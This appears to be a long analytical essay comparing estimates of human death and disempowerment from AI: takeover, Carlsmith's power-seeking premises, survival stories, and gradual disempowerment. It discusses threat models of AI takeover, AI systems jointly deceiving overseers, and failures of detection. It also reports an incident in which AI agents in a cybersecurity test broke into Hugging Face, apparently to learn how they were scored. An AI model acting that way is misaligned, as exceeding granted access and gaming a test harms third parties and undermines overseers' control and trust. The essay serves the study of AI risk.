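Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect a much worse result. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the book's website, they argue that if we rush into building smarter-than-human AI, the most likely outcome is that it consumes the Earth for resources and kills everyone in the process. They describe scenarios in which people survive, but consider them unlikely and most of them still catastrophic. They explain that the book's title doesn't claim complete certainty, and compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison.

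They agree with Greenblatt about what happens if the AIs have no reason to spare anyone, but disagree with him about how likely the AIs are to have such a reason and how strong it would have to be.

Greenblatt argues that AIs with full control would lose very little by keeping people alive. They could keep building until they had the capacity to make shelters, put people in them, and then carry on. He thinks this would probably delay them by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. Distant galaxies are always moving out of reach, so any delay would permanently put some resources beyond them, but he estimates the loss at well under a billionth of everything they could ever use. Even sparing the Earth itself would probably mean giving up less than a billionth.

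One commenter replied that a billionth of the reachable universe might still be an entire galaxy. Let $W$ be the value to the AI of all the resources it could reach, $f$ the fraction it loses by sparing people, and $V$ the value it places on their survival. It spares them if

$$V > fW$$

If $V$ is a fixed amount, a small $f$ doesn't help much, because $W$ is enormous. An AI that valued humanity as much as a thousand solar systems would still give it up for a galaxy. The commenter compared this to a shopper who likes peaches a hundred times as much as apples, and so buys only peaches rather than spending one percent of the budget on apples.

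Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of concern, in which an agent will give up a small share of its wealth however rich it becomes. Then $V = \varepsilon W$, and the AI spares people whenever $\varepsilon$ is larger than $f$, however large the universe is. He argued that people often behave this way, and that even those with fairly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth, or a planet of aliens, to gain one more galaxy. His critics accepted that humans have such scruples but saw no reason to expect them in an AI produced by a very different process.

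Sparing humans would take little of an AI's resources, but that helps only if the AI's concern takes the right form, and Greenblatt's 85% already assumes that some motive of that form is likely. A reader of Redwood Research's copy of the post put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. The reader argued mainly that AIs would care about humans in a way that really benefits them only if alignment work went very well, in which case there would probably be no takeover. A takeover would therefore be evidence that the AIs don't care. Changing only the 85% in Greenblatt's calculation to 12.5%, and keeping his later allowance for stronger motives, cuts the chance that people are spared from about 72% to 11%, which brings his conclusion close to Yudkowsky and Soares's.

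Greenblatt attributes about 60% of his optimism to trade, in which somebody else rewards the AI for keeping humans alive, rather than to kindness. The other party might be an alien civilisation that the AI meets later, or one that it can never contact. Philosophers call the second case acausal trade, where each side does what the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same. In a later comment he put the chance that AIs care enough on their own at 35%, and the chance that trade would give them enough incentive at 75%, provided that they care about such trades and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the two were independent and the AIs always cared about trade, there would be an 84% chance that at least one of these motives would be present. If only half of AIs cared about trade, that would fall to 59%.

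Another commenter suggested that alien buyers might instead want a frozen copy of humanity or a pleasant zoo, and that an AI unsure of its future customers would do best to scan everyone and keep the recordings. Greenblatt thought that keeping people physically alive would be little harder than scanning them, since the main drawback for the AI either way is the short delay while it gathers everyone up. Trade of this kind is still a weak basis for a survival estimate, because it requires distant buyers to exist, to want these particular humans alive, and to outbid anyone with other plans.

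An AI's slight concern for people also does little to protect them during the takeover itself. An AI only somewhat stronger than humanity has to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and it might release a virus or start a nuclear war to remove the threat. Greenblatt points to human coups, which usually kill few people. His critics reply that coup leaders spare people because they want subjects to rule, while an AI with enough robots wouldn't need any. His better argument applies to a slow takeover, in which an AI that is steadily gaining power has little to gain from a massacre that might provoke a response. The death toll therefore depends more on the takeover's speed and on rivalry between AIs than on how much an AI cares about people.

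### Half of humanity, or all of it

John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt on LessWrong, expected either relatively few deaths or extinction. He thought it unlikely that an AI would care enough to keep some people alive but not enough to avoid killing billions by accident. He also argued that humans who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, and would either win early or give the AI a reason to exterminate them.

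Levin also argued that deaths in a disaster can rise very suddenly once protections fail. Hospitals hold down deaths in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army protects civilians until it loses. He compared takeovers to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board. Unlike passengers on a plane, however, humanity is not all in one place. Past wars and plagues have often killed a large part of a population and left the rest alive, so intermediate death tolls may be more common than the comparison suggests.

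He gave a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. Given a takeover, he put expected deaths at about 89%. He showed no working, but the number follows if takeovers make up exactly the first two groups and the middling disasters kill half of humanity on average:

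$$\frac{0.29 + 0.08 \times 0.5}{0.29 + 0.08} \approx 0.89$$

This reading assumes that every takeover kills at least 1% of people. If 10 of the 63 points were instead takeovers in which hardly anyone dies, expected deaths given takeover would fall to about 70%. Much of the difference between 89% and Greenblatt's 50% could therefore come from how such takeovers are counted.

These estimates can help separate the chance that everyone dies from the chance that most people die, which Christiano did not do. The table multiplies his 22% chance of takeover by different chances of extinction given takeover. It also counts all of his 9% for other causes as extinction, as he roughly did. For Levin it uses 78% (29 divided by 37), which includes cases where a tiny remnant survives.

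| Chance of extinction given takeover | Extinction through takeover | Extinction from any cause | Some humans survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (Greenblatt) | 5.5% | 14.5% | 85.5% |
| 78% (implied by Levin) | 17% | 26% | 74% |
| 100% | 22% | 31% | 69% |

The last two rows exceed Christiano's own ceiling of 20% because he thought takeovers were less deadly than those rows assume. With his probability of takeover, going from Greenblatt's estimate of how deadly a takeover would be to certain death lowers the chance of survival by only about 17 percentage points. Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic than that, so they must also think takeover is far more likely.

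Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, is also more pessimistic than the Christiano of 2023 about takeover. In 2026 he put it at about 35% within ten years, and said that he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Multiplying the two gives

$$0.35 \times 0.25 \approx 0.09 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.35 \times 0.50 \approx 0.18$$

or a 9% chance of a takeover that ends in extinction, and an average of about 18% of living people dead as a result of takeover.

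The 9% includes extinctions that happen after the first ten years, so it isn't directly comparable with Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, although the two are close. Hubinger's figure covers deaths within ten years, while Shlegeris's ten-year limit applies only to the takeover. Greenblatt counts extinction at any time in the 300 years after a takeover, provided that the takeover causes it. If AIs seized power in 2035 and the last human died as a result in 2300, that extinction would count towards the 9%. Greenblatt expects most of the deaths within a few years of takeover and thinks that full extinction could take considerably longer. The 18% is therefore closer to a ten-year figure than the 9% is, but it still includes deaths after the ten years if the takeover comes late in the decade.

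## Estimates built by multiplying premises: Carlsmith and the survival stories

Christiano published little of the reasoning behind his 22% chance of takeover, so readers have few specific claims to dispute. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, broke the probability of a similar outcome into parts that people could dispute one at a time. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) set out six claims about the years up to 2070, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied these to get about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe.

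### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). They beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Power helps with almost any objective, so Carlsmith worries that an APS system with a faulty objective would seek power and work against anyone who tried to stop it.

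In the table, a "safe" system is one that doesn't seek power in unintended ways in the situations it encounters. The last two columns give the chance that the argument fails at each premise, in which case humanity escapes this particular catastrophe.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, if those above are true | Chance the argument fails here | Same chance, once APS systems are feasible and in demand |
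|---|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 35% | – |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 13% | – |
| Safe APS systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look worth using | 40% | 31% | 60% |
| Some APS systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7% | 14% |
| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 8% | 16% |
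| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| **All six are true** | | **5%** | **10%** |

Carlsmith found it especially hard to judge how difficult it would be to build safe systems. He expected great difficulty in building one that would never seek power under any circumstances, because developers select systems that score well on tests but don't directly control or understand their objectives. But developers can limit what a system encounters, watch it, and train it strongly against any power-seeking they see. They also have commercial and legal reasons not to release a system they distrust.

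If safety did turn out to be that much harder, Carlsmith expected the less responsible developers to use unsafe systems anyway and others to follow to avoid falling behind. He gave a 35% chance of avoiding a trillion dollars of damage, mainly because early accidents might lead people to act, the systems might be limited in what they could do, and everyone has strong motives to prevent such costly mistakes. A trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He thought damage on that scale was still very far from humanity losing all its power, so he put the chance of one leading to the other at 40%.

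About half of his 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe came from people not being able to build APS systems by 2070, or not having much reason to. Once they can build them and want to, the first two factors drop out:

$$0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.10$$

A machine-dominated economy would remove nearly all of that reassurance. The exception is an economy that runs on specialised systems that don't plan or understand power, which Carlsmith thought possible. If we keep the 80% for incentives in the calculation to allow for this, the risk is about 8%.

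The 10% covers the years between the arrival of APS systems and 2070, which could be only a few or many more than ten. It's also the probability that humanity is disempowered in a way that ruins its future, which people could survive. If a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, as Greenblatt estimated, the 10% corresponds to about a 2.5% chance of extinction.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, without giving new probabilities for the premises. Even certainty about the first two premises would raise the product only to 9.9%, so faster progress in AI can't fully explain the change. He must have become more worried about a later step or about scenarios the premises leave out. If the first two probabilities stayed the same, the new total implies a risk of more than 19% once APS systems are feasible and in demand, which is close to Christiano's 22%.

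These numbers are all uncertain. Carlsmith's original estimate was 5%, but it ranged from about 0.1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises. He also said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

### Whether AI systems would keep each other in check

Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the outside reviewers Open Philanthropy asked to comment on the report, thought Carlsmith had greatly underestimated people's ability to regain control (*Alignment report reviewer questions*, 2021). He argued that competition already holds back powerful agents whose aims differ from everyone else's, such as China and Amazon, and that other AI systems would restrain a misaligned one in the same way. He added that governments could stop shipments of computer chips or bomb data centres. He thought many different AI systems would have to fail in the same way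 and deceive people together to disempower humanity.

Carlsmith answered that humans also compete with each other, and no single human has taken over the world, yet chimpanzees are still at the mercy of humans as a whole. Many AI systems could fail together without conspiring, because if nobody has worked out how to build a safe APS system, every one that gets built will be unsafe. People could tell one unsafe system to fight another, but to help it win they would have to give it more resources and freedom, and it might seek power itself.

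Aschenbrenner also imagined a frightening accident that leads to a moratorium while people use narrower AI to solve the safety problem. Carlsmith thought this required a system powerful enough to scare the whole world into giving up a very profitable technology but not powerful enough to win, and there might not be many such systems.

Competition would protect people best while they and the tools they control are still serious competitors. Carlsmith regarded any advantage other than safe APS systems as a temporary fix at best. In a machine-dominated economy people do almost none of the work, so they would need at least some capable AI systems to be reliably on their side. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore more reassuring about the transition than about the years after it.

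### Four survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) instead described four ways humanity might survive. A scientific barrier might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research that would make it so. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might give it no reason to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that tries.

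Humanity is doomed only if all four survival stories fail. The probability of doom is therefore the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is one in sixteen, or 6.25%.

In a machine-dominated economy, the barrier and the ban would almost certainly have failed already. Cappelen and colleagues call AI extremely powerful if it could threaten humanity's survival, and they don't think this requires superintelligence. Millions of human-level systems in charge of much of the economy and its weapons could be enough. People could still ban further research, but the existing machines would keep running the economy, and a ban becomes harder as people depend more on AI. With only two stories left, the 50% assumption gives a 25% chance of doom.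 The next table shows the same change for the other examples in the paper.

| Chance that each story works | Doom from today | Doom once the barrier and the ban have failed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for all four | 0.01% | 1% |
| 50% for all four | 6.25% | 25% |
| Barrier 10%, ban 20%, benign goals 50%, detection 40% | 22% | 30% |
| Barrier 5%, ban 30%, benign goals 20%, detection 10% | 48% | 72% |
| 10% for all four | 66% | 81% |

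Cappelen and colleagues don't adopt any of these as their own estimate. They reject the 90% example as too confident and conclude only that the chance of doom is significant, "say at least 5%".

They had several reasons to doubt the two remaining stories. Companies will want AI workers that promote one firm's interests against another's, so the systems will have goals that conflict with those of some humans. Almost any goal also requires scarce resources, and a system may resist human control even if it is not hostile to humans. If one developer created an AI that left people alone, others would keep building more useful ones.

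Detection depends on fallible inspectors and switches, so each system carries a small risk, and these risks add up. AI could help improve the safeguards, but new capabilities would still sometimes arrive before safeguards that could handle them.

The argument about detection mainly concerns the long run, and the paper's time frame is a few thousand years. If the 25% risk were spread evenly over 2,000 years, the risk in the first ten years would be about 0.14%, but it would be close to 25% if nearly all the danger came at the start. The paper also counts a drastic fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, as doom, so the chance that at least some humans survive the first decade could be far higher than 75%.

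In a reply in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Svarc questioned whether the paper rules out an optimist who gives each of the four stories a 90% chance. To do so, its challenges would have to make that much confidence in each story unreasonable. Even then, the risk could still be below 5%. Someone who gave each story a 70% chance would estimate the risk of doom at 0.8%, and four equal chances would have to be no higher than about 53% each for the risk to reach 5%. After the transition, only two stories remain, and a 70% chance for each gives a 9% risk. An optimist would then need to give each one 78% to keep the risk below 5%.

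### Whether long chains make the risk look too small

People who are reluctant to call anything nearly certain will lower the final probability with each premise they add. At 90% per premise, three premises give 73% and ten give 35%. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, praised the report as clear and well reasoned, but he thought that survival, rather than catastrophe, required many things to go right. If survival needs five successes, each 80% likely, its probability is only 33%. Eli Lifland, another reviewer, had a similar complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Carlsmith had asked whether humanity would avoid a catastrophe, and Lifland thought it would be better to ask whether humanity would reach a state in which one was extremely unlikely. By that standard,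 getting to 2070 with dangerous systems still running wouldn't count as success.

Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This isn't a strong test, since he admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. But Soares also used three steps. He gave 85% to APS systems becoming feasible by 2070, then 95% to safety being much harder, and 95% to catastrophe following from that, for a total of about 77%. So the number of steps can't explain the gap between 5% and 77%.

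For *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay entered in a Future Fund contest, Alex Bates surveyed 42 people from the AI risk community. They estimated the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, assuming somebody invents AGI, and the probability of each step towards it. The direct answers averaged 23.2%, while multiplying the average answers for the steps gave 18.7%. For the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Splitting the question lowered the answer by a fifth to a quarter, which is small compared with the disagreement over the premises. However, the same people gave both sets of answers and may have tried to make them match.

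In the online discussion of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one commenter said that good forecasters often split an estimate into premises because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. However, the longest chain this commenter remembered using had four steps. Carlsmith added that a single overall guess can hide how many things have to happen. He expected most people who disagreed with his 5% to disagree with particular premises, and judging by the numbers from Soares and Bates, he seems to have been right.

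Correlation is a more serious problem. Multiplying doesn't require the premises to be independent, but each probability has to take full account of the earlier premises being true, and people may not adjust enough. Suppose there is an even chance that AI systems are naturally cooperative, so that benign goals and detection would each work with a probability of 90%. Otherwise the systems are hostile and good at hiding it, and each would work with a probability of only 10%. Both stories then have a 50% chance on average, but the chance that both fail is

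$$0.5 \times 0.1^2 + 0.5 \times 0.9^2 = 0.41$$

instead of 0.25. If benign goals have failed, the systems are probably the hostile kind, and the chance that detection works falls from 50% to 18%. Cappelen and colleagues describe the challenges to their stories as structurally independent, but they also accept that AI in conflict with people would be harder to oversee. Anyone who uses 50% for detection has to mean 50% after learning that the AI is hostile.

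Both calculations also leave things out. Carlsmith's 5% is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, partly because people might build APS systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases, and he didn't count catastrophes in which people misuse AI that remains under their control. Leaving out a survival story makes the estimated probability of doom too high, because each extra way to survive lowers it. Cappelen and colleagues mention some odd cases, such as several hostile AI systems locked in a stable conflict with each other, and treat them as extreme forms of their existing stories.

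### Bates's simulation

Carlsmith multiplied single numbers, although he was unsure of every one. Bates gave each step a range of values based on the survey, then had a computer repeatedly draw a value for each step and multiply the values. Each product is the risk in one possible world. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates gave a best estimate of 1.6% for the risk from out-of-control AGI and judged that the true risk was more likely than not below 3%.

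The results are low because a single low value makes the whole product low. Suppose catastrophe takes two steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 99% or 1%. Of the four equally likely combinations, one gives a risk of 98% and the other three each give a risk below 1%. The risk is therefore probably tiny, but the average over the four is 25%.

Bates's 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, convert each of the $n$ simulated risks $p_i$ into odds, multiply the odds together, take the $n$th root, and convert the result back into a probability:

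$$\bar{o} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}, \qquad \bar{p} = \frac{\bar{o}}{1+\bar{o}}$$

The ordinary arithmetic mean of the same risks was 9.65%, six times as high.

Critics argued that only the arithmetic mean gives fair odds for a bet. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a ball is drawn from a bag with 1% black balls or a bag with 50%. Over many rounds, black comes up 25.5% of the time, which is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%, and anyone who relied on it to offer ten to one against black would lose money over time. Bates regarded both means as crude summaries, slightly preferred the geometric one, and cared more about the spread of results. Forecasters use geometric means to combine different people's opinions, but that is a different task from averaging one person's uncertainty over possible worlds.

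Humanity's chance of survival works like the chance of drawing a black ball, so the arithmetic mean is the right average. It gives a risk of 9.65%, almost the same as the 9.9% from Carlsmith's premises without the first two. Multiplying the average survey answers gives a higher risk, 18.7%. If the computer draws each step independently, uncertainty alone can't explain this difference, because the average of the products equals the product of the averages however wide the ranges are. The difference would then have to come from how Bates turned the answers into ranges.

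Drawing the answer to each step separately also loses some of the correlation between answers. Someone who thinks AI will be hard to align may also think people would lose a struggle with it, but the simulation can combine a pessimist's answer about alignment with an optimist's answer about the struggle. This makes very high risk estimates rarer than they should be.

The spread in risk is still useful. The risk was below 1% in about a third of the simulated worlds and above 35% in about one in thirteen. Bates therefore wanted more research into which kind of world we live in, starting with the probability that alignment is easy.

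### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published reports on the attack in August. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. This fits Carlsmith's argument, in which a system seeks access or control because doing so helps it achieve some other objective.

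The attack bears most directly on Carlsmith's premise that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look worth using, because OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to prevent it and failed. The agents also planned and hacked well enough to get into a real company, which supports his premise that APS systems are feasible.

The attack is much weaker evidence about what happens next. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) separates the claim that some misaligned systems will seek power from the claim that this will permanently disempower humanity. The attack supports only the first claim. It happened during a test, it caused far less than a trillion dollars in damage, and people regained control.

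Carlsmith expected a good number of such warnings before any very large failure, and his estimate allowed for people responding to them. Suppose the attack raises someone's probability that safety is much harder from 40% to 60%. Their estimate of the risk, once APS systems are feasible and in demand, then rises from about 10% to 15%. If they also expect a strong response and so lower the probability of a trillion dollars of damage from 65% to 45%, the risk falls back to about 10%.

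The attack matters for the survival stories too. OpenAI traced it to its own agents only after it was over, so detection failed, but OpenAI could still contain the agents. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident could lead to a ban if AI clearly caused it and developers couldn't easily have avoided it by adjusting the system. The attack meets the first condition, but people who share LeCun's view that such incidents come from bad engineering would deny that it meets the second.

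The many agents that took part in the attack together all came from one company, so their cooperation does little to undermine Aschenbrenner's expectation that AI systems would keep each other in check. He was relying on competition between systems with different owners, such as the American and Chinese militaries.

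## Losing control without a takeover: gradual disempowerment and Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that seek power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could permanently lose control even if no AI system tries to take it. In its scenario, firms and governments replace people with machines because machines do the work better or more cheaply, and each replacement removes a reason for institutions to look after people. In 2025, the machine learning conference ICML published a shorter version, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, as a position paper, a category for papers that argue for a view.

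### Why institutions have served people

Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people to function. A firm needs staff, a state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and an idea needs human minds to spread. Even a ruler who cares nothing for the population loses revenue and an army if people starve. Once machines supply the work, the taxes and the force, rulers and firms no longer have this second reason to serve people. People can still vote and shop, but they can no longer back up their demands by withholding something that others need.

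Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, whose governments get their revenue from oil or other resources instead of taxing their citizens, and tend to be less accountable to the public. A government that got its revenue from taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position. It might also not need human soldiers, whose refusal to fire on crowds has ended many regimes.

Culture has a similar safeguard. An idea that badly harms the people who hold it tends to die out with them, but it could keep spreading if AI systems wrote and read most of what circulates.

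Losses in one of these areas speed up losses in the others. Companies that employ hardly anyone can spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suit them, and machine-made media can persuade voters that those laws are sensible. Attempts to fix one area can also make people more dependent on another. If people rely on the state to tax the machines and pay everyone an income, their welfare depends on the state just as the state stops needing them.

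### From wages to transfers to enforcement

The first step is the loss of wages. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a pathway in which widespread use of AI leads to the loss of viable jobs, and then to people being unable to afford basic survival needs. Savings, insurance and welfare can keep people who lose their jobs from reaching that last stage, so the paper places much of the protection between the two, in managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met.

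People without wages live on capital or on transfers. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which the human share of wealth and influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer meet their own needs. The first can go a long way before the second begins. Suppose humans own all capital at the start, the total grows by 30% a year, and the human share shrinks by 8% a year because people spend and pay taxes while machine-run firms reinvest everything. After ten years humans own only

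$$0.92^{10} \approx 43\%$$

of the total, but the total is almost 14 times as large, so they are six times as rich as they were. That wealth would buy plenty of manufactured goods. Land is different, because nobody can make more of it and its price could rise with the wealth of the other bidders.

A share or a pension is worth something only if others honour it, and today human judges, officials and police enforce such claims. In a machine-dominated economy, a shareholder who suspected a machine-run company of cheating her could hire a machine lawyer to argue before a machine judge, using accounts that no human could follow. Kulveit and colleagues cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on the possibility that humans become too weak to keep their property rights, and Beren Millidge, who argued that owning capital won't prevent disempowerment.

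Transfers are even less secure than shares, because a government can cut them without taking anything people legally own. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, discussed this in an interview that 80,000 Hours released in January 2026. He expected many people whose only income was a state payment to become full-time activists, because lobbying would be the only way left to get ahead. They might also have to compete with virtual beings for the money. He said the resources that support one "legacy human" could perhaps run millions of virtual beings that seem more sympathetic and morally superior, and supporting the human would start to look irresponsible.

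### How quickly people could die

Kulveit and colleagues think this process could plausibly end in extinction, but losing influence doesn't kill anyone directly. In the example above, the human share would take about 55 years to fall to 1%. To reach 1% in ten years, it would have to shrink by 37% a year. Such slow erosion is therefore mainly a danger for later decades, and mass death within a few years would require something more abrupt.

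A government might stop its payments, or a new law might cancel human shareholdings, before people have found another way to live. That could kill billions, but people who grow their own food would survive for as long as they kept their land. Everyone would die only if machine industry also took or poisoned the land, water and air that people need, or if a war killed the survivors.

The speed of the first of these depends on growth. If machine industry started with 1% of the world's farmland and its land use grew by 30% a year, it would occupy about 14% after ten years and all of it after 17 or 18. If its land use doubled every month, as the economy does in Hanson's forecast, it would occupy all the farmland in under seven months. Land use needn't grow as fast as output, and people would probably resist long before machines took all the land. Still, the gradual route is much more dangerous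 within the first decade if the economy grows at Hanson's pace than if it grows by 30% a year.

### Whether property, demand and governments would protect people

Some people accept that human labour will lose its value but expect a comfortable retirement, much as Hanson hoped for humans in an em economy. Like Hanson, they argue mainly that powerful parties rely on the same property rules that protect humans. Even the strong have reason to keep those rules when nobody knows who will be strongest next year and everyone gains from investment and trade. Robbery also takes organisation, so a group may never take someone's land even if it would gain by doing so. Americans, for example, have left the Amish in possession of good farmland.

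However, a law can single out humans without threatening anyone else. For example, a high enough tax on land would force out everyone who earned less from it than a machine could. It would fall mainly on people, who need land to live on, and machine-run firms might welcome it as an efficient reform. The argument from uncertainty is also weaker here. AI companies may not know which of them will be strong next year, but they would all know that humans were getting weaker. Unlike Hanson's ems, AI systems might have no social ties to humans and no retirement of their own to protect.

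Human demand is another defence, but it protects people only while they have income, so it can't also guarantee that income. Firms will compete to feed and house people who have money, and people who own the firms can tell the machines what to make. In the example above, humans would still hold 43% of all wealth after ten years, and hardly any industry could ignore customers that rich. But firms can also sell to each other. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell have described a "production web" of companies that run without human involvement and stop serving human values. A chip maker could supply a robot maker, which supplies a mine, which supplies the chip maker.

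Governments might step in before any of this happens. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that they show a society moving towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real people notice what is happening to them, form movements and fight over it. He draws on the history of weapons, where inventors make a technology possible but people decide whether to use it. He expects AI to spread at different speeds under different regimes and some trends to reverse, and he thinks the most serious disruption may come from the mere expectation of very advanced AI.

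This is a good reason to doubt that the whole process will run smoothly. It is less useful for estimating survival *after* machines have taken over most work, because by then much of the resistance will have failed or settled for concessions. A general strike is a threat only while employers need the strikers. Concessions won earlier, such as a constitutional right to a share of machine profits, could still protect people. Resistance can also be dangerous in itself, and Jedlička thinks major social conflict is more likely than these scenarios imply.

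Rentier states offer some reassurance that people would survive, but less that they would keep control. Kuwait and Qatar pay generous benefits to citizens whose taxes they hardly need, and Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. But the people who run those states are human and have relatives among the citizens, so the comparison fits best if a few humans still control the machines.

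In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch proposes strengthening industries that specifically care for humans, such as medicine, while people still can, so that powerful companies would lose money if humans died out. He wants these industries to gain enough from AI over about five years for humans to keep pace with machines. Like the rest of the opposing case, his plan depends on somebody paying companies, such as hospital companies, to care for humans.

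In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the paper by Kulveit and colleagues but was more pessimistic than they were about the remedies, and knew of no good proposed solution. He also thought humans were unlikely to survive disempowerment for long.

### Probabilities for this route

Critch has given one of the few explicit probabilities for death by this route, which he calls industrial dehumanization. In this scenario, companies gradually automate a set of industries that can together sustain an economy without people, and humanity then dies from causes such as pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict. In the current version of *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he puts 44% on this happening between 2030 and 2040, with the last humans dying between 2040 and 2050. He describes this as four-fifths of the total, which implies a total of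 55%. Kulveit and colleagues quote an earlier version, in which the total was 50% and the figure for 2030 to 2040 was 40%.

The estimate rests largely on Critch's expectation that a significant and increasingly powerful fraction of humans will be fine with machines replacing humanity. But if everyone is dead as early as 2035, he thinks it is more likely that people lost control of AI than that they gave up their place willingly.

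Critch expects the last deaths between a few years and two decades after the process takes hold, so much of the 55% may fall outside the first ten years. But machines able to run mines, farms and factories without human help would probably also make it easy to kill people quickly, by design or by accident. Some of the deaths he attributes to slow industrial change might therefore come sooner and from another cause.

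Duvenaud gives a higher number for a much broader event. He told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in August 2025 that he put the chance of doom by 2100 at 70–80%. By doom he meant the destruction of much of what humanity values, which people could survive, whether or not gradual disempowerment caused it. Christiano's 15% for irreversible damage without takeover or mass death would also include some outcomes of this kind. Converting either number into a chance of dying would require a further estimate of how often disempowered people die.

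### Growiec and Prettner's four branches

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner put gradual and sudden loss of control into the same model. They start from transformative AI, which lets machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. People may then cede control to AI, because a firm that waits for human decisions loses to one that doesn't, or AI may seize control in pursuit of its own goals. Growiec and Prettner call both an AI takeover, which is broader than the usual meaning because the first kind needn't happen against anyone's wishes.

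Their model has four branches, each with a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened:

- $p_1$ is the chance that transformative AI arrives within the chosen period.
- $p_2$ is the chance that it then makes the most important decisions and humans can't interfere.
- $p_3$ is the chance that the AI in control is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with long-run human flourishing.
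- $p_4$ is the chance that an AI that starts out aligned is non-corrigible, meaning that its goals go wrong later and it won't correct them.

If AI never arrives, life goes on much as before. If it arrives but humans keep control, growth speeds up, but slow human decisions prevent an explosion. An aligned and corrigible AI in control brings enormous abundance. Everything else is doom, by which they mean extinction or permanent disempowerment:

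$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1p_2\,[\,p_3 + (1-p_3)\,p_4\,]$$

Growiec and Prettner illustrate this with nine sets of numbers, each chosen to come close to a well-known person's or group's total. The one for Hinton uses 0.7, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6, which gives

$$0.7 \times 0.9 \times [\,0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.6\,] = 0.63 \times 0.76 \approx 48\%$$

close to the 50% that they took for him from a list by the campaign group PauseAI. (His usual figure in the press is 10–20%.) The table gives seven of the nine sets. The last two columns divide out $p_1$, and then $p_2$ as well, to give the risk once transformative AI exists and the risk once it is in control.

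| Whose total it imitates | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | p(doom) | Once AI arrives | Once AI is in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | – | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 48% | 68% | 76% |
| Yoshua Bengio | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 38% | 75% |
| Dario Amodei | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 65% |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% | 15% | 19% |
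| Superforecasters | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.38% | 1.9% | 19% |
| Yann LeCun | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 2% |

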